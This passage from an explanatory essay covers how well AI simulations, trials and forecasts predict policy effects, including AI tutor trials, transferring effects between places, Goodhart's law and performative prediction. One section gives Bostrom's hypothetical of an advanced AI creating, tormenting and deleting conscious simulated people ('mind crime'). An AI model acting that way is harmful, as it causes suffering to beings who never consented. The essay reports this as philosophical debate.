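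A stronger LLM may not be enough to predict answers to less familiar questions. Peng and colleagues tried newer models, including GPT-5 and Google's Gemini 3 Pro, and none did better overall than GPT-4.1. They also trained a conventional statistical model on as many as 650 people's answers to each new question, and the correlation between its predictions and other people's answers stayed below 0.29. The 500 earlier answers apparently contain limited information about how someone will answer a new question. Still, the twins matched the correlation of a statistical model trained on about 180 people, without seeing anyone's answers to the new question.

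Special training might help, but the evidence is mixed. The Decoder's *Making AI chatbots helpful weakens their ability to simulate human behavior* describes a study in which Centaur, a model trained on behavioural data, matched people's behaviour much better than ordinary chatbots did, even on new tasks. But Peng and colleagues found that twins based on Centaur did worse than those based on GPT-4.1.

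### How governments and researchers use simulated people now

GovTech, Singapore's government technology agency, has built Echo, a tool public officers can use to test a draft announcement on simulated citizens. These citizens are based on transcripts of real focus groups and respond with possible objections. GovTech's *Before It Goes Public* describes a test on a S$2 billion plan to help employers pay for wage increases. A simulated small-business owner objected to the cost and regulation, and a simulated intellectual asked what would happen when the support ended after three years.

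The test did not measure how closely these reactions matched the public's. GovTech uses them to decide what to ask in real focus groups, not to predict public opinion, so an objection can be useful even if few citizens share it.

The most ambitious simulation is much harder to check. *S2-MAS* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026), a project based at the University of Hong Kong, used survey data to construct 500 million fictional Chinese households and simulated borrowing by 12 million of them. Each household decided whether to make a 20,000 yuan purchase on credit, then faced the same decision with the purchase and credit limit raised to 30,000 yuan. A small model trained on financial surveys made the choices, and ordinary accounting rules tracked the debts for a year. The larger purchase and limit raised average spending by 2,887 yuan and the share of households that defaulted by 1.7 percentage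 points.

Li and colleagues tested the model on survey answers it had not seen in training. It was right 74.6% of the time, compared with 71.8% for always guessing the most common answer to each question. GPT-6 Astra scored 69.3% on a smaller sample. The model can predict some survey answers, but these tests don't show how real households would react to a higher credit limit.

The simulation also had errors that including millions of households does not correct. All 2,364,307 households whose decision-maker was 65 or older put off the purchase in both cases. In a smaller test, raising the purchase and credit limit by half increased average spending by 17,148 yuan when the instructions were in English, but by only 1,194 yuan when they were in Chinese.

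### Two simulators can agree about the past and disagree about a new policy

A simulator that reproduces the past perfectly may still be wrong about a new policy. Suppose every poor family in a country has always received $100 a month, and 60% of their children have always attended school. One simulator calculates attendance as 40% plus 0.2 percentage points for every dollar paid. Another puts attendance at 60% whatever the payment. Both fit the past exactly. If the government doubles the payment, the first predicts 80% attendance and the second predicts 60%.

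A government could find out which simulator was right by paying $200 to a randomly chosen group of families. More records from the same past would not help, because the payment never varied in them.

Li and colleagues simulated the spending of 1,060 Chinese households around a 2018 tax cut, then compared the forecasts with what the households had spent that year. The tax cut was worth an average of 221 yuan per household in the simulated period. One simulator used an economic model of a perfectly rational household. The others used language models with 4 billion and 9 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers inside a model.

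| Simulator | Average error in yearly spending | Predicted effect of the tax cut on spending |
|---|---|---|
| Rational household | 53,128 yuan | +250 yuan |
| Smaller language model | 53,990 yuan | +503 yuan |
| Larger language model | 51,312 yuan | −904 yuan |

The errors differ by only about 5%, partly because all three forecasts used the same figures for the first eight months of the year. Yet the two language models made opposite predictions about whether the tax cut would raise or lower spending. The larger model had the smallest error, so anyone who chose a simulator by its accuracy on yearly spending would have chosen it. But it also made the least believable prediction, that a household with an extra 221 yuan would spend 904 yuan less.

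### Can a simulator earn trust?

Defenders of simulation can reply that if a simulator has correctly predicted the results of many trials, it deserves trust in similar cases, even without proof that it is right about everything. People trust a thermometer on the same basis, after many accurate readings. Chetty and colleagues compared their statistical twins with 37 trials, so they could say how large the twins' errors were.

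We can roughly estimate how many trials a simulator needs to predict correctly before it can be trusted. If it correctly predicts the direction of the effect in five trials out of five, its true failure rate could still be as high as 45%, because a simulator with that failure rate would get all five right about one time in 20. After 40 correct predictions out of 40, the same reasoning gives a limit of about 7%. These limits apply to the direction of an effect, not to its size.

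The calculation assumes that the new case resembles the trials in the record and that nobody adjusted the simulator to fit those trials' results. A model that has accurately predicted the effects of school grants in rural Mexico deserves some trust about a grant 20% larger in the same villages, but its predictions about how the grant would change family size over several decades need separate evidence. Simulations can therefore make some further trials unnecessary, but mostly by extending the results of earlier ones.

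### Could a simulation harm the people inside it?

The tests described so far compare simulations with what people do or say. To find out how an unfamiliar experience would feel, an AI might have to simulate a person in far more detail, perhaps down to individual brain cells. In his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom warned that such a simulation might be conscious. An advanced AI could create vast numbers of simulated people to learn about human psychology, make them suffer, and delete them once they were no longer useful. Bostrom called this "mind crime".

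The argument depends on two claims. The first is that feelings come from how the parts of a brain interact, whatever the parts are made of, so a computer that reproduced the interactions would reproduce the feelings. The second is that no simpler method could predict how a person would feel in a completely new situation. If both are true, an AI that tested a cruel school on simulated children would have to cause real suffering to predict it, so the simulation would itself be a trial, run on participants who had not agreed to take part.

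The philosopher John Searle rejected the idea that running the right program is enough for a mind. A simulated storm leaves nobody wet, and Searle saw no more reason to think that a simulated brain would feel anything. Supporters of integrated information theory, such as the neuroscientist Christof Koch, also doubt that an ordinary computer could be conscious, because they think consciousness depends on a system's physical structure. But some simulations do reproduce the real thing, as a simulated calculator does when it adds. The philosopher David Chalmers asked what would happen if surgeons gradually replaced a person's brain cells with chips that worked the same way. The person would go on behaving normally and describing the same experiences, and Chalmers found it hard to believe that the feelings could fade without the person noticing.

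The claim that prediction requires so much detail is easier to doubt. A doctor can predict that a broken leg will hurt without creating another mind in pain, and McFadden predicted the use of a railway with a short list of weights. But the doctor relies on what people with broken legs have reported. No such reports exist for an experience that nobody has had, so a detailed simulation would be more useful and harder to avoid.

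In 2008 the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky proposed, as a safeguard, that an AI test every simulation before running it. The test would certify some programs as definitely not people and answer "don't know" about the rest, and the AI would run only the certified ones. The test would not need to identify every conscious program, but it must never certify one as not a person. Nobody has yet found a reliable test of this kind for detailed simulations of human beings.

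## Why does the same programme help in one place and not in another?

Forecasts and simulations mostly extend the results of earlier trials to new cases. They are useful only if a programme's effect in one place is a good guide to its effect in another, and often it is not. In three trials reported in 2026, students who had an AI tutor did better in Sierra Leone, slightly better in Tennessee and worse at an American university.

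### Three trials of AI tutors

Google and Fab AI's *Teaching with Gemini* (2026) describes a trial in 12 schools in Sierra Leone. In half of the 48 classrooms, teachers built some of their maths lessons around Google's AI tutor. They introduced the topic, had pupils work in pairs through it with the tutor, and then led a class discussion.

In *One Click Away*, Oreopoulos and Low (2026) tested Khanmigo, the AI tutor on the learning website Khan Academy, in 18 Tennessee middle schools. Pupils who were behind in maths practised on the website during their daily remedial sessions and could open the tutor whenever they wanted help.

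In *The Effects of Access to a Course-Integrated AI Tutor on Student Performance*, Liu, Sweet and colleagues randomly chose which of 30 instructors at the University of Maryland would add an AI study assistant to their course websites. Students could choose whether to use it.

| | Sierra Leone | Tennessee | Maryland |
|---|---|---|---|
| Students | 1,763 pupils aged 13 or over | Pupils behind in maths, grades 6 to 8 | 2,379 undergraduates |
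| Length | 8 weeks | 2 school years | 1 semester |
| Comparison group | Ordinary maths lessons | Ordinary remedial sessions, often with other software | Similar courses without the assistant |
| Outcome | Independent maths test | Standard maths test | Final course grade |
| Use | 69% reached the requested 12 hours | Median pupil messaged the tutor on a third of practice days | About 15% used it at all |
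| Effect | +0.26 SD | +0.06 to +0.08 SD a year | −0.37 SD |

These effects are not directly comparable. A course grade can depend on homework, attendance and how strictly an instructor marks, as well as on what the student has learned. In 14 of the 18 Tennessee schools, comparison pupils also practised with maths software, so that trial did not compare using an AI tutor with using no technology.

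Khanmigo may have added little to the gains in Tennessee. Oreopoulos and Low found that an hour of practice with Khanmigo available raised scores about as much as an hour on Khan Academy without AI, although the figures for practice without AI come from non-randomised studies. Pupils messaged Khanmigo in only 17% of the sessions in which they made a mistake, and 14.5% of their messages contained a mathematical question or a step of reasoning.

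The Maryland result is the hardest to interpret. Bartanen (2026) argues in *AI tutoring lowers student performance and engagement. Or does it?* that such a large effect isn't believable when so few students used the assistant. If the assistant harmed only its users, and they were 15% of the class, they would have had to lose about 2.5 SD on average (0.37 / 0.15), enough to move a student from the middle of the class to the bottom 1%.

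The assistant could have affected the other students indirectly, for example if its presence encouraged them to use other AI tools. With only 30 instructors, chance differences between them could also matter a good deal. When all courses were included, not just those taught by both groups, the estimated loss was 0.29 SD and the statistical evidence was weaker. The university's provost told Palmer (2026, *Maryland AI Research Raised More Questions Than Answers*) that the study had no clear findings, and the university has held off on a wider release.

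### Which differences need explaining?

Some of the variation between trials may be due to chance, and the two tutors may have been equally effective. The uncertainty range in Sierra Leone was 0.03 to 0.49 SD, which includes the Tennessee estimate. If the Tennessee figure were exactly right and the true effect in Sierra Leone were the same, chance would produce a gap this large about one time in nine.

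AI tools can help undergraduates as well as schoolchildren. *Instructor-designed AI improves learning in a randomized trial across 19 universities* (2026) reports a gain of 0.32 SD when instructors designed the tools for their own classes, measured mainly with supervised paper exams, where AI could not help. The gap between this result and Maryland's is too large to attribute easily to chance, but the two studies used different tools and measured learning differently.

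When a few trials differ in many ways, nobody can tell which difference mattered. It is better to vary one feature and keep the setting the same. Oreopoulos, Liut and colleagues (2026) did this in *Making AI Tutoring Productive*, with one class in the same Tennessee district. They randomly assigned which students had access to an AI tutor and whether students had to use it after a mistake. The tutor helped students correct their mistakes, but there was only weak evidence that they remembered more a week later. Oreopoulos and colleagues concluded that an AI tutor's value depends on a structure that makes students learn from their errors.

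A forecaster might instead rely on an average of many trials. *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI* (2026) puts the average effect in 14 other studies at 0.19 SD, with a range of 0.08 to 0.29. A forecast of 0.19 would have been off by 0.07 in Sierra Leone, about 0.12 in Tennessee and 0.56 in Maryland. The range covers only the uncertainty in the average, so it doesn't indicate how large such errors could be, and the results of individual trials vary much more widely.

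### How well do other studies predict a new one?

The same difficulty arises with older and simpler programmes. Vivalt's *How Much Can We Generalize From Impact Evaluations?* (2020) first analysed the 635 evaluations mentioned earlier, which cover 20 kinds of programme in developing countries, including school meals, deworming, bed nets and cash transfers (listed in the paper's slides). It found that the effects of the same kind of programme varied a great deal.

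According to *Generalisability*, a chapter in an online guide to trial design, using the result of one study in the collection to predict whether a similar study would find a positive or negative effect gave the right answer 61% of the time, compared with 50% for a coin toss. The predicted size was typically wrong by about 249%. That figure sounds worse than it is, because percentage errors become huge when the actual effect is small. For example, a forecast of 0.07 SD for an effect of 0.02 SD is off by only 0.05 SD, but this is an error of 250%.

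Combining all the other studies of a programme gives better predictions than relying on one study. The median error is then the 0.093 SD given earlier, but some predictions were very wrong, which raises the average error Vivalt reports to 0.170 SD.

Some of the variation is predictable. Vivalt found that programmes run by governments had smaller effects than those run by academics or charities, even after allowing for study size. Accounting for such features noticeably reduced the unexplained variation. A comment that appears to be Vivalt's, in *Do Prof Eva Vivalt’s results show ‘evidence-based’ development isn’t all it’s cut out to be?*, reports that geography had little or no effect on the results, and argues that people pay too much attention to the setting and too little to how a programme is run.

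A programme can also seem to fail in a new place because it never worked as well as the first reports suggested. *Generalisability* describes how Stefano DellaVigna and Elizabeth Linos compared trials of small changes meant to influence behaviour, such as rewording a letter. In trials published in academic journals, these changes raised the share of people who did what was wanted by an average of 8.7 percentage points. In 126 trials that two American organisations ran for government, the average increase was 1.4 points. DellaVigna and Linos attributed about 70% of the gap to journals' preference for striking results, which small trials can produce by chance.

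### The nutrition programme that did not travel

The remaining differences between places are real, and the philosopher Nancy Cartwright has an influential explanation for them. A programme usually works only when other conditions, which she calls support factors, are also in place. Evening tutoring, for example, may need a late bus, because children who cannot get home afterwards won't come.

Cartwright's best-known case is a nutrition programme in the Indian state of Tamil Nadu. From 1980, its workers weighed young children, gave extra food to those who were not growing well and taught mothers how to feed them. In a World Bank paper, *India’s Tamil Nadu Nutrition Program*, Heaver (2002) calls it one of very few programmes in the world to have reduced malnutrition on a large scale and over a long period. Bangladesh began a similar programme in the 1990s, but evaluators found that it did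 little for children's nutrition.

In *Evidence-Based Policy* (2012), Cartwright and Jeremy Hardie explain the difference partly by who controlled the food. The programme taught mothers, which made sense in Tamil Nadu, where mothers usually bought the food and shared it out. In many Bangladeshi households the husband did the shopping and his mother decided who ate what, so a child's mother could learn everything the programme taught and still be unable to change what her child ate. Some families also gave a child less of their own food once the child was receiving the supplement, so it replaced meals instead of adding to them.

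A perfect trial in Tamil Nadu would have correctly measured the average effect among families in which mothers mostly controlled the food, but that average would not have shown that their control mattered. Cartwright and Hardie suggest looking for a more general description of why a programme works. "Teaching mothers improves children's diets" was true in Tamil Nadu but mostly false in Bangladesh, while "teaching the person who controls the food improves children's diets" could be true in both. The more general description would have led the Bangladeshi programme to teach different people.

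This explanation was proposed after the results were known, when it is easy to find a plausible one. Other differences may also have mattered. Heaver credits Tamil Nadu's success to careful analysis before the programme was designed, strong political commitment and good organisation in the villages, any of which might have been weaker in Bangladesh. Some later evidence does support the explanation. Nguyen, Frongillo and colleagues (2018) studied a nutrition programme for pregnant women in Bangladesh that also involved their husbands, and concluded that involving the husbands contributed substantially to the improvement in the women's diets.

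### Carrying an effect to a new population

If a forecaster knows which support factor matters and how common it is in each place, a simple formula adjusts the effect. Let z stand for the kinds of household:

average effect in the new place = the sum, over every kind z, of (effect on households of kind z) × (share of kind z in the new place)

Suppose a nutrition programme raises the share of well-nourished children by 20 percentage points in households where mothers control food spending, and by 2 points where they do not. Mothers control spending in 70% of households in the region that tested the programme, but in only 20% of households in a region that may adopt it.

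Tested region: 0.7 × 20 + 0.3 × 2 = 14.6 points

New region: 0.2 × 20 + 0.8 × 2 = 5.6 points

If nobody recorded who controls spending, the forecaster sees only the average and predicts 14.6 points for the new region, which is 2.6 times the true effect. A larger trial in the first region would only make the forecaster more confident of the wrong number. If the trial recorded who controls spending but nobody knows the shares in the new region, the forecaster can say only that the effect will be between 2 and 20 points.

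A survey could fill that gap cheaply. If interviewers asked 200 households in the new region who controls spending and 20% said the mother does, the standard error of that share would be about 2.8 percentage points. The effect differs by 18 points between a region with no such households and one with only such households, so the survey would add a standard error of only about 0.5 points to the forecast (18 × 0.028). A trial with 200 households would have a standard error of about 7 points, so when the formula applies, one good survey question can be much more informative than a small trial.

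But the formula applies only if the effect on each kind of household is the same in both regions. If water in the new region is often unsafe, illness might cut the benefit from 20 points to 10 where mothers control spending. The true average would then be 0.2 × 10 + 0.8 × 2 = 3.6 points, but the formula would still give 5.6. The forecaster would need to know about the water and anything else that changes the effect and differs between the regions. Judea Pearl and Elias Bareinboim have worked out how to identify which of these facts are needed, using a causal model that someone must supply.

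Pupils' earlier skill may explain most of the gap between the AI tutor trials in Sierra Leone and Tennessee, but it is hard to be sure. In Sierra Leone, the benefit was 0.195 SD larger for each extra SD of earlier skill in maths. The Tennessee pupils started about 0.7 SD below the average for their grade. Adjusting the Sierra Leone result for this gives 0.258 − 0.7 × 0.195, or about 0.12 SD, which is much closer to the Tennessee result. However, a pupil who is below average in Tennessee may know more maths than one who is above average in Sierra Leone, so the adjustment may not be valid. Oreopoulos and Low also found no clear sign that weaker pupils in their own trial benefited less.

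### Could an AI have the local facts?

An AI that has read every published trial might guess that control over food matters. It would still need to know who controls the food in a particular region. People have long argued that no central authority can have enough knowledge of this kind.

In his 1945 essay *The Use of Knowledge in Society*, the economist Friedrich Hayek argued that nobody could ever gather in one place the information needed to plan an economy. He was replying to Oskar Lange and Abba Lerner, who held that a planning board with enough information could run one efficiently. Much of this information consists of passing details that only the people on the spot know, such as which ship is about to sail half empty or which machine is standing idle. These details would be out of date by the time a report reached the planners.

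Hayek thought that prices let people respond to facts they don't know. If a tin mine closes, the price of tin rises, and manufacturers everywhere use less of it without knowing why. But no price reflects who shares out the food in a household, so the people who run a nutrition programme have to find that out some other way.

The political scientist James Scott was more concerned with practical skill. In *Seeing Like a State* (1998), he described how governments simplify the places they manage so that officials can understand them from a distance, and how their plans fail when the simplification leaves out something important. In the 1970s Tanzania's government moved millions of people into planned villages, where it expected to provide better services and modernise farming. Scott argued that the move made much of the farmers' knowledge useless, because what they knew was about the soils and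 weather of the land they had left.

Scott called such knowledge *metis*, a Greek word for practical skill learned through experience. One of his examples is the advice Native Americans gave settlers in New England to plant corn when the oak leaves were the size of a squirrel's ear. The rule works better than a fixed date because the leaves come out later in a cold spring. It is easy to write down, and any AI trained on enough text will have read it, but someone still has to look at an oak to know whether to plant today.

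### The case that AI changes this

*AI's Use of Knowledge in Society* (Brynjolfsson and Hitzig, 2025) argues that Hayek was right about the planners of his time but that powerful AI weakens his conclusion. AI can make old paper records searchable, use recordings and transcripts of people at work to learn skills they find hard to explain, and find patterns that no person would notice, such as signs of fraud in millions of payments. A shopkeeper once knew better than a distant executive which customers loved peppermint ice cream, but Walmart can now learn this at its headquarters from its till records.

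AI can also process far more information than a human manager. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig conclude that central control becomes more practical and efficient, especially where many local decisions depend on one another. They predict larger companies and less freedom for local managers, and warn that political power could also become concentrated.

Their argument is strongest for facts recorded as a by-product of what people do. A supermarket records every sale, so headquarters doesn't have to ask anyone how much ice cream it sold. A poor household that buys rice at a market leaves no such record, and if it did, the record would show who paid but not who ate the rice. Outsiders most often want to run programmes in places that tend to have the fewest records.

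Another difficulty follows from their own model. A manager who controls a café benefits from learning what the neighbourhood likes, but has less reason to learn this if headquarters takes control. An AI that learns by recording local experts could therefore end up with fewer experts to learn from, though Brynjolfsson and Hitzig think the gains from coordination can outweigh this loss.

Goldfarb, in *Artificial intelligence and decentralization*, replies that AI could just as well move decisions away from the centre. Staff at headquarters also have knowledge that is hard to write down, for example about marketing and supply chains, and AI could give it to a local restaurant owner. The same could be true of social programmes. A health worker who knows which grandmother runs which household might use an AI that draws on the results of hundreds of earlier trials. It may be easier to give the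 health worker those results than to give a ministry everything the health worker knows. Goldfarb's argument depends on many people having access to powerful AI, and he notes that this would also give more people access to dangerous tools.

Peter Boettke and Rosolino Candela (2023), economists in Hayek's tradition, make the more basic objection that much of the knowledge a planner would need does not exist until people trade with one another, so a planner could not collect it even with more computing power. Hayek had moved towards this view by 1968, when he described competition as a way of discovering facts that nobody would otherwise know.

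### Facts that do not exist yet

Someone already controls the food in a Bangladeshi household before any programme begins, even if nobody has written down who. A surveyor or health worker can find out, and an AI given the answer can use it in the formula. More sensors, better records and greater intelligence would all make such facts easier to obtain.

Nobody can record how many hours pupils spend with a new tutor until they have it. Google and Fab AI knew the schools in Sierra Leone, had trained the teachers and had built the tutor, but the amount of use still surprised them. They had expected modest use because only about 5% of people typically take up a new tool of this sort when it is voluntary. Instead, 69% of pupils reached 12 hours, and some classes used the tutor for twice as long as requested.

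Pupils in Tennessee made little use of Khanmigo, which at first they had to open by clicking an icon. In January 2026 Khan Academy tried an obvious remedy, making it open automatically shortly after the page loaded, but Oreopoulos and Low found no detectable change in how often pupils wrote to it.

An AI can still try to predict such behaviour, as it predicts the results of trials, and it may often predict it well. People's past responses to similar software are some guide to how they will respond to a new tutor. But even with complete records of a school as it is today, the AI would still have to predict that response, whereas it could look up who buys the food if it had complete records of the buyers.

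People often reveal these facts soon after a programme starts, so learning them may not take a full trial. Maryland could have seen from its usage logs, well before final grades came in, that most students were ignoring the assistant. But a check in the first few weeks might have been misleading, because the students who did use the assistant mostly used it around exam time.

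## What changes when a policy applies to everyone or people react to the forecast?

A programme can do well in a trial in the right town with the right people and still disappoint when the town offers it to everyone. A small trial barely changes wages, competition for jobs or people's expectations, but a large policy can change all of them. Even a forecast can change what people do if enough of them read it.

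### Jobs for some at the expense of others

Imagine 100 people competing for 50 jobs. An agency coaches 50 of the people, chosen at random, and 30 of them find work. That leaves 20 jobs for the other 50 people. A trial would measure employment rates of 60% and 40%, an effect of 20 percentage points. But if the agency coached all 100 people, there would still be only 50 jobs, and half the people would be out of work.

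The trial misleads because the uncoached group does not show what would have happened without the programme. Its members would have had a 50% chance of a job if the agency had coached nobody. Holland's notation gives each person two possible outcomes, which only makes sense if a person's outcome does not depend on who else receives the intervention.

*Do Labor Market Policies Have Displacement Effects?* (Crépon, Duflo and colleagues, 2012) describes a French trial that could detect this problem. The government was paying private agencies to give intensive help to graduates who had been looking for work for at least six months. In each of 235 local job markets, the researchers randomly chose what share of these graduates to offer help: none, a quarter, half, three-quarters or all. They then randomly chose which graduates got the offer. This let them compare graduates who got no offer both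 with neighbours who did and with graduates in places where nobody did.

Eight months later, among graduates who had no job at the start, those offered the programme were 2.5 percentage points more likely to have a job lasting at least six months than neighbours who weren't offered it. An ordinary trial would have made only this comparison, and the programme would have looked like a success. But those neighbours were 2.1 percentage points less likely to have such a job than graduates in places with no programme, so most of the apparent benefit was a loss to the comparison group.

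Only about a third of the graduates offered the programme took part. For every 1,000 who did, researchers running an ordinary trial would have attributed 57 extra jobs to the programme. Crépon and colleagues estimated that 36 of the 1,000 had a job because of the programme, while 48 of roughly 2,300 non-participants in the same areas missed out on a job because of it. They warned against taking the net loss of 12 jobs too seriously, because chance could explain it, but they found no evidence of a net gain. By 12 months, even the participants' advantage had disappeared.

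The evidence of displacement is stronger for some groups and job markets than for others. The 2.1-point loss was only borderline significant, and it did not clearly grow with the share of graduates who got an offer. It was clearest among men and in areas of high unemployment during the 2008 recession. According to J-PAL, a network of researchers who run randomised trials on poverty, graduates without an offer in the most competitive job markets were 7.7 points less likely to have lasting work. There was no sign of displacement where jobs were easier to find.

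A small trial can also make a policy look less useful than it is. Vaccinating a few people in a city protects mainly those people, but vaccinating most of the city can stop an outbreak and protect everyone else too.

### The same contracts under a charity and a government

Scaling up a programme often means handing it from a charity to a government. *Experimental evidence on scaling up education reforms in Kenya* (Bold, Kimenyi and colleagues, 2018) tested whether this handover matters for contract teachers, who work for a fixed term, usually for less pay than permanent staff. In theory, schools can renew only the good teachers' contracts, which gives teachers a reason to work hard.

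The researchers randomly divided 192 state primary schools into three groups of 64. In one group the charity World Vision managed an extra contract teacher at each school, in another the government did, and the last group got no extra teacher. The teachers' contracts were identical in both groups that got one. After about 17 months, pupils' test scores were 0.18 standard deviations higher in the schools where the charity managed the teacher than in the schools without an extra teacher, but only 0.02 higher where the government did.

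If only the charity had run the trial, contract teachers would have appeared to work, as they had in earlier trials in Kenya and India. The gap between the charity and the government is less certain than it appears from these figures, because it is clear only after adjusting for each school's earlier performance. In a simple comparison of final scores, the gains were 0.15 SD under the charity and 0.12 SD under the government.

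During the trial, the government hired 18,000 contract teachers across the country. The national teachers' union demanded permanent jobs and union wages for them. Bold and colleagues suggest tentatively that the dispute made teachers on government contracts doubt that keeping their jobs would depend on their performance. A small charity project would probably not have provoked such a dispute. The government also paid its teachers late more often and visited its schools less.

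A forecaster who knew Vivalt's finding that government programmes tend to have smaller effects could have expected the national policy to achieve less than the trial. But to predict its result, the forecaster would also have needed to know which version the government would choose. The largest gains in the trial, about 0.4 SD, came from combining higher pay with training for the committees of parents and staff that oversee schools. The government left the most successful features out of the national programme. Programmes don't always become less effective when governments run them, and Bold and colleagues cite large deworming campaigns as a success.

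### The Lucas critique

If the explanation for Kenya is right, the policy changed what teachers expected, which changed how they worked. In 1976 the economist Robert Lucas argued that a similar problem undermined the models economists used to forecast the effects of policy. Those models relied on patterns in how people had behaved under the old policy, but people might behave differently once they understood the new one.

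Take a country where inflation has varied around 2%, so workers and employers agree wages on the assumption that prices will rise by 2%. When prices rise faster than that, labour becomes cheaper than employers expected and they hire more people. Say that

unemployment = 6 − (inflation − expected inflation),

with everything in percent. As long as people expect 2%, years with 2% inflation have 6% unemployment, and years with 4% inflation have 4% unemployment. An AI with perfect records of those years might advise the government to keep inflation at 4% and enjoy low unemployment for good.

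The advice works in the first year. Then workers notice that prices keep rising by 4% and ask for higher wages to match. Expected inflation becomes 4% and unemployment goes back to 6%, so the country has higher inflation and no extra jobs. The records were accurate, but they covered a period when people expected 2% inflation.

Lucas's remedy was to model what people want and how they form expectations, because these may stay the same when a policy changes. The models of Mexican school grants and of the BART railway followed a similar strategy, and worked better when people faced choices like those in the data.

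### When a measure becomes a target

People also change their behaviour when someone rewards or punishes them according to a measure. In the 1970s the psychologist Donald Campbell argued that the more a society relies on a statistic to make decisions, the more people will distort both the statistic and the activity it is supposed to track. This is known as Campbell's law. One of his examples was a scheme in Texarkana that paid a company according to pupils' test results. The company's staff taught the pupils the answers to questions on the test.

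The economist Charles Goodhart made a related point in 1975 about British attempts to control the money supply. Goodhart's law holds that a statistical pattern tends to break down once officials use it for control. The anthropologist Marilyn Strathern later gave the law its popular form, that a measure stops being a good measure when it becomes a target.

Suppose a school district knows that reading ten more books a year raises a pupil's test score by five points. It then pays schools for every book their pupils read. Teachers hand out shorter books, the average pupil reads ten more books a year, and scores barely change. The forecast of five points was reasonable for the books pupils used to read, but the payments changed which books they read.

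The French job programme may have had a milder version of this problem. Most of an agency's fee depended on placing a graduate in a job with a contract of at least six months and on the graduate still having work six months later. Crépon and colleagues expected the largest effect on fixed-term contracts, because these were the cheapest way for an agency to earn its fee. All the gains did come from fixed-term contracts, with no increase in permanent ones. Graduates did get jobs, but the count of placements overstated how much the programme improved their prospects.

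A target distorts a measure more when people can easily improve the number without improving what it is meant to measure. A hospital can shorten its official waiting list by changing who counts as waiting, but hiding deaths is much harder.

### When people react to the forecast itself

Publishing a forecast can help make it true (a self-fulfilling forecast) or false (a self-defeating one). *Performative Prediction* (Hardt and Mendler-Dünner, 2023), a survey of research on such forecasts, gives the example of a traffic service that predicts a quiet road, which drivers then switch to and fill. *Scoring Rules for Performative Binary Prediction* (2022) points out that voters may stay at home if a forecast makes their candidate's victory look nearly certain, which makes the result closer.

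Say a town publishes a forecast every morning of how full its swimming pool will be, as a percentage of capacity. Some people stay away if they expect a crowd, so if the town forecasts f%, the pool ends up (100 − 0.5f)% full. A forecast of 50% would be wrong, because the pool would be 75% full. The town can still publish an accurate forecast by choosing 66.7%, because 100 − 0.5 × 66.7 is about 66.7.

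A forecaster who doesn't know the formula can still find this number by using each day's actual crowding as the next day's forecast. The method fails if people react three times as strongly, so that crowding is 100 − 1.5f, or zero when that would be negative. A forecast of 40 would still come true, but the method moves the forecasts away from it.

| Day | Mild reaction: forecast | Actual | Strong reaction: forecast | Actual |
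|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50 | 75 | 50 | 25 |
| 2 | 75 | 62.5 | 25 | 62.5 |
| 3 | 62.5 | 68.75 | 62.5 | 6.25 |
| 4 | 68.75 | 65.6 | 6.25 | 90.6 |
| 5 | 65.6 | 67.2 | 90.6 | 0 |
| 6 | 67.2 | 66.4 | 0 | 100 |

When people react mildly, each forecast is half as far from 66.7 as the one before. When they react strongly, each forecast is 1.5 times as far from 40 as the one before, until the pool alternates between full and empty.

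Smaller corrections would help. If the forecaster moved only halfway towards each day's result, the forecasts in the strong case would be 50, 37.5, 40.6 and 39.8, which approach 40. But if crowding were 100 − 4f, even moving halfway would overshoot by more each day. To choose a safe step, the forecaster needs some idea of how strongly people react.

### When can a public forecast be true?

In 1928 the economist Oskar Morgenstern argued that accurate public forecasts of the economy were impossible, because people would act on them and change the outcome. In 1954 Emile Grunberg and Franco Modigliani, writing about prices, and Herbert Simon, writing about elections, showed that accurate public forecasts are sometimes possible. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner explain that an accurate public forecast must exist if the outcome stays within fixed limits and changes without sudden jumps as the forecast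 changes.

A square graph shows why. The forecast runs along the bottom, from 0 to 100, and the actual result runs up the side on the same scale. The diagonal from the bottom left corner to the top right contains every point where the forecast equals the result. Another line, from the left edge to the right edge, shows the result each forecast would produce once people react to it. If that line has no breaks and stays inside the square, it must touch the diagonal somewhere, and at that point the forecast is true.

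The argument fails if people's behaviour jumps at some forecast instead of changing gradually. Suppose everyone comes to the pool when the forecast is 50 or lower, and nobody comes when it is higher. Then no forecast can be true. *Epistemic Limits of Empirical Finance* (2023) notes that some critics think continuous reactions are so unrealistic that the 1954 result rarely applies. Official rules can also cause jumps, for example when a school gives extra help to every pupil whose predicted chance of graduating falls below a cutoff.

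### Performative prediction

Many organisations now forecast with machine learning models and regularly retrain them on recent data, which is a more complicated version of correcting the pool forecast every day. *Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2020), which founded this field of research, studied when repeated retraining stops changing the model. The paper calls a prediction performative if it influences the outcome it is meant to predict.

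Let D(m) stand for the data that result once people have reacted to model m. Perdomo and colleagues call a model m* stable if

average error of m* on D(m*) ≤ average error of m on D(m*), for every other model m.

No other model better fits the data produced under m*, so retraining would return the same model. In the pool example, the stable forecasts are 66.7 and 40.

Perdomo and colleagues proved that retraining converges to a single stable model if

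ε < γ / β.

Here ε limits how far the data can shift when the model changes by one unit. γ measures how sharply the error rises as a model moves away from the best one, and β limits how quickly the slope of the error can change. For the pool forecast with squared errors, γ and β are both 2, so the condition requires crowding to change by less than one point for each point the forecast changes. The mild reaction, at 0.5, meets the condition, but the strong one, at 1.5, does not. Perdomo and colleagues also showed that retraining may never settle if any of their assumptions fails.

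Later research has removed much of this restriction. When people react strongly or suddenly, a single stable model may not exist or may be impractical to compute. In *The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction*, Farina and Perdomo (2026) instead update the model repeatedly with a suitable standard method, then choose at random among the resulting versions. They prove that this mixture is approximately stable no matter how people react.

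A stable forecast can still be far from what happens. In the example where the pool is either full or empty, a forecaster could choose at random between 50 and 51 each morning. The pool would be full on about half the days, so average crowding would be close to the average forecast. No other fixed forecast would do noticeably better on the same days, yet each day's forecast would be wrong by about 50 points. Perdomo (2025) proved in *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events* that a forecaster can always find public forecasts that match outcomes on average, even within many different groups of people. Such forecasts can still explain none of the variation in outcomes.

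### An accurate forecast can leave people worse off

Perdomo and colleagues describe a bank that charges a borrower more interest because it predicts a high risk of default, and the higher interest makes default more likely. Suppose a group of borrowers defaults at a rate of 30% + 0.5f when the bank predicts a rate of f and sets their interest accordingly. The table shows the average squared error for each forecast, counting a default as 1 and repayment as 0.

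| Forecast | Actual default rate | Average squared error |
|---|---|---|
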